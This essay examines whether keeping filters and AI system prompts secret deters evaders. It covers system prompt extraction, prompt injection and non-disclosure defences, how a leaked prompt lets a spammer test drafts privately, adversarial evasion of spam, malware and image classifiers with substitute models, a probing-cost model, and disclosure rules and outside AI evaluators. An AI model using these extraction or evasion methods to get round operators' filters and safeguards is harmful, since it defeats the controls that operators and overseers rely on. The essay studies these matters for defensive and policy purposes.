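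Odd wording can help show that an extracted prompt is real, much as the insults aimed at a game's customer service staff helped to trace Apple's engraving list. In August 2025, Willison examined a hidden prompt that GPT-5 seemed to receive even when developers supplied their own. The model could give the current date, so something must have supplied it. Another user had extracted a longer text containing the strange word "oververbosity". Willison couldn't confirm the text, but he found the same word in earlier leaks from OpenAI products and thought the new one was probably accurate. A model making up plausible instructions would be unlikely to produce that word.

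Changes between leaked versions are less reliable than the versions themselves. An average of 1,319 words were added or removed between consecutive official prompts for Claude's Sonnet models. In a series of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable leaks, since one user may capture a prompt with every tool turned on and the next may capture only part of it. If a rule is missing from the latest leak, the vendor has not necessarily dropped it.

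### What operators do about it

Many operators just instruct the model not to reveal its system prompt. Patsakis and colleagues looked for five defences against extraction and against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text the model reads. They found at least one defence in prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors, and most of those 35 relied on a non-disclosure instruction alone. Nearly all of these prompts became public anyway, though a collection of leaks can't show how often such defences fail.

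Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known prompt, with and without a plain instruction not to reveal it. The instruction reduced the similarity between the recovered text and the original by 6% on average, though similarity rose slightly for one model. A detailed warning about known extraction methods reduced similarity by 18.4%. With either defence, outsiders could still recover much of the prompt's meaning.

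#### Publishing the prompt

Some companies publish their system prompts. In August 2024, Anthropic announced that it would log changes to the default prompts for its apps, as Tech.co reported in *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an incident involving the chatbot. One of its engineers had already said that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

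As of November 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts for their leading systems, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. He may have been discounting xAI, whose record was uneven.

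In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line was not in any of the prompts xAI had published. The company updated its public copy by hand, so the copy could differ from the prompt Grok was using. A published prompt is therefore useful to outsiders only if they can trust the operator to keep it current, and they may have to extract the live prompt to check.

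Neither company has reported how much evasion there was before and after it began publishing. Anthropic has kept publishing for two years, which suggests that it considers the harm small, at least for the text it chooses to publish.

#### OWASP's advice

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It adds that attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of the prompt's restrictions just by using the application.

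One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only what the limit is. If only the model enforces it, a customer may be able to get the model to approve a larger payment, and hiding the number would do little to prevent that. OWASP therefore recommends enforcing important limits outside the model, in software that gives predictable results. It gives the same advice about filtering harmful content.

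The 2026 edition broadened the entry to include everything the model reads that the user doesn't see, such as tool descriptions and documents that the software looks up. OWASP tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", as quoted in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. This advice applies Kerckhoffs's principle to prompts. OWASP still regards leaks as harmful because they can make other attacks more precise, and it advises operators to keep passwords and similar secrets out of the prompt.

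### What an evader can learn from a leaked prompt

Suppose a spammer obtains the prompt for the forum's assistant. The prompt tells the assistant never to discuss gambling sites, with an exception for posts about gambling addiction. The spammer could have guessed the ban after one refusal. The exception is more useful to the spammer because it suggests disguising an advert as advice, and finding it by trial and error might have taken many probes. Zheng and colleagues list exceptions and the order of priority between instructions among the things a recovered prompt exposes.

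A prompt can also help the spammer work out which part of the system caused a refusal. If the assistant refuses to discuss a subject that its prompt doesn't mention, the cause is probably the model's training or a separate filter. The prompt wouldn't include that filter's blocklist or threshold. OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer", for example, worked outside the model, so a copy of ChatGPT's prompt probably wouldn't have included the name.

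Much of what a leak reveals is useless to an evader. In April 2026 Willison quoted an instruction for OpenAI's coding tool Codex that forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Hardly anyone would want to evade that rule or would have thought to probe for it.

Even the exact wording of a prompt doesn't determine how the assistant will behave, because a model has to interpret each instruction and may follow it in one chat but not in the next. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the text of the prompts and leave open whether differences between prompts change what the models do.

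A spammer can test a draft against a leaked blocklist with only the list and a few lines of code, but testing it against a leaked prompt also requires the model. If the forum uses a model that anyone can rent, the spammer can give that model the leaked prompt and test drafts privately, leaving no failed attempts in the forum's records. This private copy would not include the forum's keyword rules or its learned classifier, so an advert that gets past it could still be blocked on the forum.

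## Experiments on what inside knowledge is worth to an evader

Researchers can measure the value of inside knowledge, such as a private copy of a filter, by giving simulated evaders different amounts of information about the same filter and comparing how often each succeeds or how much work each must do. Most of these experiments used spam, malicious files or images instead of chat messages, and the older ones tested filters that are now 10 to 20 years out of date. Their exact numbers don't carry over to a forum or a chatbot, but the differences between well-informed and badly informed evaders are still useful.

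### Antivirus signatures

A virus scanner's signature is a rule made up of instructions from a known virus, and the scanner flags any file that contains them. In 2004, researchers tested three commercial scanners with eight known viruses. Without using any knowledge of the signatures, they produced disguised versions that looked different but did the same thing, and counted how many each scanner missed. They then recovered signatures with a version of the halving method used to find a blocked word in a post.

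One scanner's signature for the Anna Kournikova virus was a single line, about 3% of the code. The scanner missed 12% of the disguised versions, so an evader who made disguises at random would need about eight attempts (1/0.12) to get one through. An evader who knew the signature would need only one, because changing that line was enough. Keeping the signature secret therefore added about seven attempts.

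Knowing a scanner's signatures would sometimes have given an evader no advantage. Another scanner used the whole program as its signature for three of the viruses, so almost any change broke the match, and the scanner missed every disguised version.

The recovered signatures were evidently accurate. After the researchers typed them into a table in their paper, the antivirus program on one of their computers quarantined the document. But knowing one scanner's signature for a virus was little help in predicting the others', because the three companies usually picked different parts of the virus.

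### Spam filters and guesswork

A learned classifier has no single line to change. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion to their more theoretical paper, Lowd and Meek measured how many harmless words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, again trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages from 2004 or earlier. Naive Bayes weighs each word separately by how often it appears in spam and in ordinary mail, while maximum entropy sets all the weights together to separate the two as well as possible.

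| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: probes | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Probes for any helpful words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Probes for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The guesser compared public collections of ordinary writing with a public archive of spam, and chose words that were common in ordinary writing but rare in spam. This required no access to the filter. Adding random dictionary words made evasion harder, because so much spam already contained them.

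Even a spammer who knew every weight would have had to add at least eight words to get the typical blocked message past the naive Bayes filter, because the most helpful feature supplied only 13% of what the message needed. In the other filter the most helpful feature supplied 63%, so the minimum was two words. Secrecy therefore forced a guesser to add at most 104 extra words against the first filter and 147 against the second, which takes a spammer practically no effort.

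The guesser's figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever public collection worked best. News articles gave the 112-word figure for naive Bayes but 735 words for maximum entropy, so a spammer who didn't know the type of filter could have chosen badly. Old posts from Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, were a safer choice, at 257 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

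#### After retraining

Lowd and Meek's other paper had left open whether such knowledge still helps after a filter is retrained, and here they ran a first experiment to find out. When spammers used the words they had found by probing, the filters blocked 63% to 99.9% less spam. After the researchers added disguised spam to the training data and retrained the filters, blocking returned to within about 1.4% of its original level, even though the spammers used the same word lists as before.

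So the operator could make old knowledge nearly worthless by retraining. The experiment didn't include a spammer who starts a new search after each retraining, which is the case that matters in practice. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### A PDF scanner and a bad copy

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov varied the evader's knowledge more systematically. Their target was PDFrate, an online service that scored how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. The score came from the votes of 1,000 decision trees, which used 202 features of the file, such as its size and number of fonts. PDFrate's creators had publicly described 135 of the features. The simulated evader could change 68 of them without breaking the file.

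The evader knew those 135 features in every test. In some tests the evader also had the original training files, the original algorithm, or both. An evader without the training files collected 10,000 similar ones, and an evader without the algorithm used a different kind of classifier.

The researchers started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which scored 100%. One method altered each file to resemble a harmless one. It lowered the median score to 42% with knowledge of the features alone, and to 28% with all three kinds of knowledge. The other method used a substitute, a classifier the evader trained to imitate the hidden one. The evader changed each file until the substitute rated it harmless, then sent it to PDFrate. With knowledge of the features alone, this lowered the median to 34%, only six points higher than the best result with full knowledge.

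The substitute behind that result was a bad copy. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly and rated more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the evader had changed anything. An evader evidently doesn't need an accurate copy if both classifiers have learned to associate roughly the same features with harmless files.

Full knowledge also let an evader predict PDFrate's scores more accurately. An evader with the right algorithm but the wrong training files expected a median score of 18% and got 37%. One who also had the right files expected 29% and got 28%, and so could tell whether a file would pass without sending PDFrate failed drafts that might have given the attempt away.

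Šrndić and Laskov concluded that when experts pick a classifier's features by hand, the only apparent protection is to hide a critical mass of them. They may be right, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they never tested an evader who didn't know the features. The attacks worked even though 67 of PDFrate's 202 features were already hidden.

The evader also benefited from keeping its attack method secret. PDFrate's creators had proposed adding examples of expected attacks to the training data. When Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defence, it stopped the attack it was trained on, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

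### When a substitute fails

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reports much more encouraging results for an operator who keeps secrets. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (how much of the input the evader can change). The researchers varied each of these for an evader trying to fool a classifier that recognised handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy. The evader altered 100 images to fool a substitute classifier, then tried them on the real one.

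| What the evader lacked | Success on the evader's own copy | Success on the real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features | 86% | 7% |
| One layer of the network | 99% | 10% |
| Half the units in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Control over 82% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Control over 59% of the image | 80% | 34% |
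| Control over 38% of the image | 80% | 80% |

With only 100 images in each test, the difference between 3% and 7% doesn't mean much, but the drop from 80% to 20% or less is far too big to be chance. The evaders also had no warning of the drop, because with a third of the features hidden, 67 images seemed to work in their own tests and only three worked on the real classifier.

It isn't obvious why substitutes did so badly here and so well against PDFrate. One likely reason is that Šrndić and Laskov's method pushed files well into the region that the substitute classified as harmless, which left room for error. Suciu and colleagues used a method that makes small changes to an image, so a slightly inaccurate substitute could easily make the evasion fail. The quality of the substitute also matters. An earlier study had reported success rates above 80% with substitutes, which Suciu and colleagues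 attribute to training data that made its substitute a closer match.

The rows on control are the most useful for an operator. An evader who knew everything but could change only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, about as rarely as one who couldn't see a third of the features. A forum could get a similar effect by using signals that a spammer can't easily change, such as the age of an account. Unlike the protection from hiding features, this would survive a leak.

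Hiding features is also harder for a text filter than for an image or malware classifier. The researchers hid features by cropping the edges of the evader's images, but a spammer writes the post and so has all of its text. The forum could still hide how it splits up and weights the words, and what other signals it uses.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gmail used a published model to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how much the published copy helped an attacker. With ten bytes changed, attacks on the exact model succeeded 90% of the time. Attacks prepared on a single substitute, trained in the same way from a different random start, succeeded 35% of the time.

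Keeping a model private seems to protect it less than that result suggests. Attackers who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the success rate of a direct attack. The team collected 20 million files to train its substitutes, so gaining this kind of knowledge takes data and computing, but none of that work shows up in Gmail's logs.

Google has since deployed a defence developed by the team. Nasr and colleagues tested it assuming that attackers knew the whole design except for a small set of secrets, which is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended. Even an attacker with ample resources then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The original model's openness helped the attack, but it also helped the researchers find and fix the weakness.

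Other recent comparisons mostly agree that partial knowledge helps an attacker much less than full knowledge, at least for a single attempt. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari et al. (2025) found that knowing the exact model helped an attacker far more than having its training data, which was closer to knowing nothing. Against PDFrate, by contrast, the training files were the most valuable thing to know after the features. In one setting in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attackers with partial knowledge never succeeded, however large a change they made. That test used a simple model for predicting numbers, so the result may not extend to filters.

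The tests in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) are closer to the forum's problem, because the targets were hate speech detectors. Attacks using a home-made substitute typically succeeded between 21% and 52% of the time, less often than direct attacks. The range is wide because some detectors were much easier to imitate than others. An evader doesn't seem to gain much by choosing an especially robust substitute, though. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in tests on 68 image classifiers with built-in defences, the substitute's robustness made no significant difference to how well attacks carried over.

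### Counting attempts instead of successes

A success rate of 35% instead of 90% sounds like strong protection. Whether it is depends on what happens after a failure. If the evader can simply try again with a new version, and each attempt has the same independent chance *s* of success, the average number of attempts is 1/*s*. The extra attempts due to secrecy are then

1/*s*(hidden) − 1/*s*(known)

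| Filter and what the evader lacked | Success if known | Success if hidden | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's file-type model, with one substitute | 90% | 35% | 1.7 |
| Digit classifier, without 30% of the training images | 80% | 18% | 4.3 |
| One-line virus signature | 100% | 12% | 7.3 |
| Digit classifier, without 32% of the features | 80% | 3% | 32 |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the evader's chances, because a file that fails once is probably one of the harder cases. Even so, most of the apparent protection amounts to a handful of extra attempts. These take a few minutes if the filter lets people keep trying, but needing them is a serious obstacle if it bans people after one failure.

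Low success rates for attackers who lack access can also make a filter look more robust than it is. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, argues that the benefit of training a detector on attacks is best measured against attackers with full access. Tests that restrict access don't separate the detector's own robustness from the difficulty of finding a way past it from outside.

### Rules and classifiers compared

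A home-made substitute is therefore nearly as good as the original only in some circumstances. It worked well against PDFrate, where the evader knew most of the features and could make large changes. Several substitutes together worked well against Gmail's model. A single substitute did badly when the evader had to succeed on the first attempt with small changes, or when the evader didn't know which features the classifier used.

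Someone who reads "casino" on a blocklist knows for certain that a post containing the word will fail the filter, and can check any draft instantly. A copy of the rule works as well as the original until the operator changes it, so the text of a rule is more valuable to an evader than a description of a classifier, such as its categories or training data.

But a rule's text is also easier to discover by probing, unless the evader would never suspect the rule or can't see that it has fired. Each answer from a classifier reveals much less, so stealing its exact weights helps an evader more. With the weights, the evader can test any number of drafts privately, which neither a list of categories nor a poor substitute classifier can fully replace.

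An operator who has to choose what to hide should probably prioritize the classifier's weights and less obvious signals over its categories, because spammers already know, for example, that the forum objects to gambling adverts.

### A simple cost model

All of these measurements count different things, such as words, attempts and success rates. An operator who wants to know whether secrecy is worthwhile needs a common unit, and money is the easiest one. For a filter made of rules, a simple model is

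added cost per evader = probes × cost per probe ÷ number of people sharing the result

The evaders pay this again whenever the rules change. If somebody publishes the list, the added cost is zero.

Lowd and Meek reasoned similarly. They thought a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million emails past a filter, which is one test for every 100 emails. But they thought even 10,000 tests might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, since that is ten tests per account.

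Here is an example with invented figures, except that 35 probes a rule is roughly the average that researchers achieved on WeChat. Suppose the forum has 100 hidden rules and closes an account after every 10 probes, and a new account costs $5. Each probe then costs $0.50. Finding all 100 rules takes 3,500 probes and 350 accounts, so the total is

100 × 35 × $0.50 = $1,750

If 1,000 spammers share the result, secrecy has cost each of them $1.75.

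The next table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change from the example | Total cost | Cost per evader |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,750 | $1.75 |
| 343 probes a rule, as with the older WeChat program | $17,150 | $17.15 |
| Accounts cost $50 | $17,500 | $17.50 |
| The forum closes an account after every probe | $17,500 | $17.50 |
| The spammers need only one rule | $17.50 | $0.02 |
| 100,000 spammers share the result | $1,750 | $0.02 |
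| One spammer works alone | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| One spammer works alone and needs only one rule | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| All the rules change every week for a year | $91,000 | $91 |

#### Which input matters most

In the formula, doubling the number of probes doubles the cost, and doubling the number of people who share the result halves it. Sharing usually matters most because the number of sharers can vary far more than the other inputs, from one to several million. By comparison, a better probing method might cut the number of probes by a factor of ten, and a stricter sign-up process might raise the price of an account by the same factor.

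The cost also depends on how many rules the evader needs. Most spammers have one advert to post and don't care about the other 99 rules, so the cost for a lone spammer in the example falls from $1,750 to $17.50.

Operators can do little to stop people from sharing results, but they can make those results less useful to others by giving each group of users slightly different rules. Swire's warning that shifting defences also burden honest users applies here.

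Operators have more control over the cost of a probe, as the comparison between WeChat and Apple showed. In the example, making accounts cost $50 raises that cost as much as banning an account after every probe, without punishing people who break a rule by accident. But the operator has to charge everyone more to join or require something hard to get, such as a local phone number.

Changing the rules works too, but the $91 in the table overstates the benefit to the operator. No forum can replace all its rules every week, because it will still need to block casino spam the next week. If it replaced a tenth of them each week, the annual cost would be about $10.70 for each of the 1,000 spammers, plus a few probes to find out which rules had been dropped.

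Sharing a workaround can also lead the operator to change the rules sooner, because a workaround that 100,000 people use is easy to notice. Lowd and Meek expected words that spammers overuse to stop working soon after the filter is retrained. A spammer may therefore do better to keep a good workaround secret. If sharing does make the operator respond sooner, it will reduce the cost by less than the formula suggests.

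#### Classifiers in the same model

The formula needs two changes for a learned classifier, because the evader may pay a fixed amount to build a substitute and may then have to make several attempts with each message. At $0.50 per attempt, as in the forum example, the 1.7 extra attempts from the Gmail comparison would cost about $0.87 per message, and the 32 extra attempts from the test with hidden features would cost about $16.

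Those attempts are harder to share than a list of rules, because each new message may need its own series of them. If 1,000 spammers have different adverts, they can all use the same substitute, but each might still have to make their own attempts. Secrecy could therefore add more work to evading a classifier than to evading a blocklist, even if each spammer needs only a few extra attempts. None of these experiments measured that work on a live service, so the idea still needs to be tested.

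#### What the model leaves out

In the model, the only penalty for being caught is a lost account, but an operator who notices the probing can also change the rules early, return misleading answers or take legal action. The model also leaves out time. At 100 probes a day, the 3,500 probes in the example would take five weeks, which is too long for somebody who needs to run an advert this weekend.

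It also doesn't account for people who give up. Someone who leaves after one error message never sends a second probe, so secrecy may have stopped that person without requiring any measurable effort from them. Secrecy shouldn't get credit for all such cases, though, because a person who won't try a second wording probably wouldn't look up a published blocklist either, unless somebody else had turned it into a convenient tool.

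The formula fails for entries that nobody can guess, such as a scrambled web address. It would give an enormous value for keeping such an entry secret, even though the spammer who owns the address already knows it. The value of secrecy should depend on how hard it is for the rule's targets to learn the entry.

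## What secrecy hides from users, auditors and regulators

The cost model counts only the burden on evaders. Hidden rules also harm people who aren't trying to evade anything, and those people usually can't tell. In mid-2021, for example, Apple's filter in Taiwan blocked the name of Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs from iPad engravings. A ministry employee who tried to have it engraved would have seen an error message suggesting initials or an emoji.

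### Faults that outsiders found first

That rule was one of 31 that Apple had dropped in Taiwan by February 2022, when Citizen Lab repeated its tests. Nearly all of them concerned mainland politics. Another of the 31 blocked any text containing the character for "central", and Apple also removed it in Hong Kong and mainland China, probably because it was so broad. Customers could not look up these rules or the changes to them. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* concludes from Apple's public documents that the company had not disclosed what it would refuse to engrave.

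The reconstructed list also had gaps. Apple's engraving filter blocked one anti-Asian slur in Canada and the three Chinese-speaking regions but allowed it in Japan and the United States. Customers are unlikely to report such a gap, since only the person who typed the slur sees that the filter accepted it.

No one outside GitHub could show that Copilot's blocklist contained "Palestine" and "socialist" as well as slurs until Dolan-Gavitt matched words to the list's hashes.

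Both companies could have found these entries themselves. At five seconds a word, one person can read 1,170 entries in under two hours, and GitHub presumably had the list in readable form. A reader from Taiwan would have noticed the problem with "Communist Party" within minutes. Probably nobody read the lists looking for this kind of fault. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that no company wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry", and a reviewer worried about that might well count a ban on "Israel" as a success.

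Exposure only partly changed Apple's filtering. After the same report covered its rules in Taiwan and Hong Kong, Apple stopped its political blocking in Taiwan but went on blocking "freedom of the press" and "true universal suffrage" in Hong Kong. Carelessness could explain how the rules got into both lists, but not why Apple kept the Hong Kong ones after reading about them. Citizen Lab found no Hong Kong law that required such broad blocking, and knew of no other major American technology company that blocked so broadly there. The researchers thought it plausible that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government. Apple had not answered their questions when they published.

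Some faults are harder to find by reading a list. Apple's filter rejected "banner" even though the word isn't on its list, so a reviewer would have had to run ordinary words through the filter or look at rejected engravings to find the fault. TOM-Skype's staff could have sent one test message to discover that their new entries did nothing. In both cases the operator had far better access than the outsiders who found the fault, but apparently less reason to look for it.

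The published cases are nearly all failures, because nobody writes a report when a company notices a silly entry and deletes it. They therefore don't show how often internal review works.

### What the law makes operators disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to describe in their terms how they moderate content, including any automated tools. Under Article 17, a service that hosts people's posts must also give the author a statement of reasons when it removes a post or makes it less visible. The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible and cover the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the post broke, and any use of automated tools.

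Under this article, if the hobby forum hid the post about the poker-faced goalkeeper, it would have to tell the author that the post looked like gambling promotion and that a filter had caught it. It could probably still withhold the word "poker", because the article doesn't mention keywords.

The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam. The exemption is sensible because spammers would learn more from an explanation than anyone else. But the forum has to decide whether a post is spam before it knows whether it owes an explanation, so if the filter mistakes a harmless post for spam, the person who wrote it may not get one either.

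The Act also lets approved researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights, and a national regulator decides on each request. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. A researcher who could justify a request for a blocklist would not need to send half a million probes to reconstruct it. Most of these provisions probably don't cover Apple's engraving shop or Copilot, since neither publishes users' posts.

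California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful AI models and focus on catastrophic risks, such as help in making biological weapons. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce those risks. Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years.

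New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows the Californian model, including on redactions. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by letting state officials request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

Neither law would have made GitHub publish its word list. A developer can comply by stating that it filters requests about biological weapons, without revealing any of the rules. The duty to keep the full text may be more useful for finding faults than the duty to publish, because an investigator with legal powers can later compare the full text with the published version.

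### China's keyword libraries

China specifies the filters themselves in much more detail. Its national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It sets minimum sizes for a provider's keyword library and for two banks of test questions.

| Item | Minimum size | Minimum for each subject | Updated at least |
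|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each of eight risks to "socialist core values", 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each subject, such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender | Monthly |

The minimums for each risk add up to only a quarter of the required total:

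8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500 keywords

A provider can choose the other 7,500 from whichever risks it likes.

The numbers come from an appendix marked "for reference", and the "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. The main text requires providers to use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type, but it sets no size for the keyword list. Still, the standard supports the official filing process for public AI services, so a provider that wants approval has a good reason to reach 10,000 keywords. In a note to its English translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

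Providers don't have to show the keywords to anyone outside government. They must tell users what the service is suitable for, what its limitations are and, in summary, which models and algorithms it uses. They must also announce that they may suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

Even so, the minimum gives outsiders a lower bound on the library's size, which is very hard to learn by probing. A researcher who has found 300 blocked words on a service that follows the standard has at most 3% of its library. By comparison, ConceptDoppler's random control group only narrowed the total to between 400 and 3,900. Group testing also works best when the tester knows roughly how common listed words are, and the standard provides a starting figure. The standard also lists the subjects covered and implies that any copy more than a week old is probably out of date.

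This supports only limited inferences. The appendix treats the library as preparation for a safety assessment, which includes checking training data, so the filter on a live chatbot may use a shorter list. A provider could also satisfy the weekly update requirement by adding one word. The minimum of 10,000 keywords encourages padding, and the easiest way to pad a list is to copy someone else's. Copying is apparently how the address of a defunct fan forum ended up in Apple's filter.

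The standard leaves keyword lists more exposed when the model runs on a user's own device, because the device must have a security module that checks the model's output with keyword libraries or similar technology. The provider must update the libraries when the device is online. Anyone who owns such a device can try to extract the list, as researchers did with TOM-Skype.

The most useful item for finding errors is the bank of questions that the model should answer. It gives the provider's staff a reason to look for wrongful blocks, and GitHub and Apple seem to have lacked such a reason. But the provider writes the questions, so it can leave out any that it would rather the model didn't answer.

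### Publishing part of a list

An operator who won't publish a blocklist can publish its categories, as Microsoft and Amazon do. That gives users a rough idea of what to avoid and evaders almost no new information. But categories would not have exposed the faults described above. "Offensive terms" is a reasonable name for a list of slurs, and nobody would guess from that name that the list contained "liberal". Apple told Citizen Lab that its rules depended on each region's laws and regulations, and only the entries gave reason to doubt this.

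Another option is to publish the entries after a delay. This suits rules against a particular spam campaign, which are worthless once the campaign ends. How long to wait depends on how quickly rules expire, and the Great Firewall provides a rough example. Of 451 entries from 2014 in simplified Chinese or Latin script, 78 still worked about six years later. If entries had disappeared at a steady rate, half would have gone after

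6 × ln 2 / ln(451/78) ≈ 2.4 years

A censor that published its list after two and a half years would still reveal many rules still in force, mostly the ones it cared about most, because entries about the Tiananmen protests never expire. Delay also makes publication less useful to the people the filter affects. Customers in Taiwan who learned in 2024 what Apple had blocked in 2021 could have done nothing about it.

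Publishing some blocklist entries is dangerous even if it doesn't help anyone evade the filter. Coded terms that people use to trade child abuse material would work as search terms on other sites, and a well-chosen list of words about making weapons could point a beginner towards the right subjects. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't address this risk, because the harm happens outside the filter, whether or not it is running.

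This is a good reason to withhold those entries, but not the thousand others on the same list. An operator could publish the rest and state how many entries it had removed and on what subject, much as SB 53 requires for frameworks. Readers would have to trust the label, because a section marked "child safety" could contain anything and the public would have no safe way to check. Apple's 2021 proposal to check users' photos met the same objection. The public would therefore depend on an independent person who had read the withheld entries, especially the most dangerous ones.

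### Letting auditors see the rest

Two AI companies made agreements of this kind in late 2026. They mainly cover the companies' models and safety practices, not blocklists, but an auditor of a filter would need answers to the same questions about access and redaction.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's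 *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among these categories.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for Apollo and Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements by Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

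| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
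| Other terms | No veto over publication | No published results on internal-only models | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator can reveal about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish a record of what OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI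 Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge.

#### The first redacted report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of such terms. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

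A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason for withholding something from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

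Byrne's distinction is right for filters too. Nearly every argument for hiding a blocklist is about what evaders or strangers would do with it, not what a regulator would do. The remaining worry is that the regulator might leak it.

METR's right to comment on redactions has proved useful because METR doesn't always object to them. In March 2026 it examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that disclosing them would have added little to public understanding. That gives readers more reason to take the November warning seriously. Four of the five redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. In this small sample, Anthropic withheld much more because of competition than because of the danger of helping criminals, although Anthropic would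 add that a faster race between AI developers is itself a danger.

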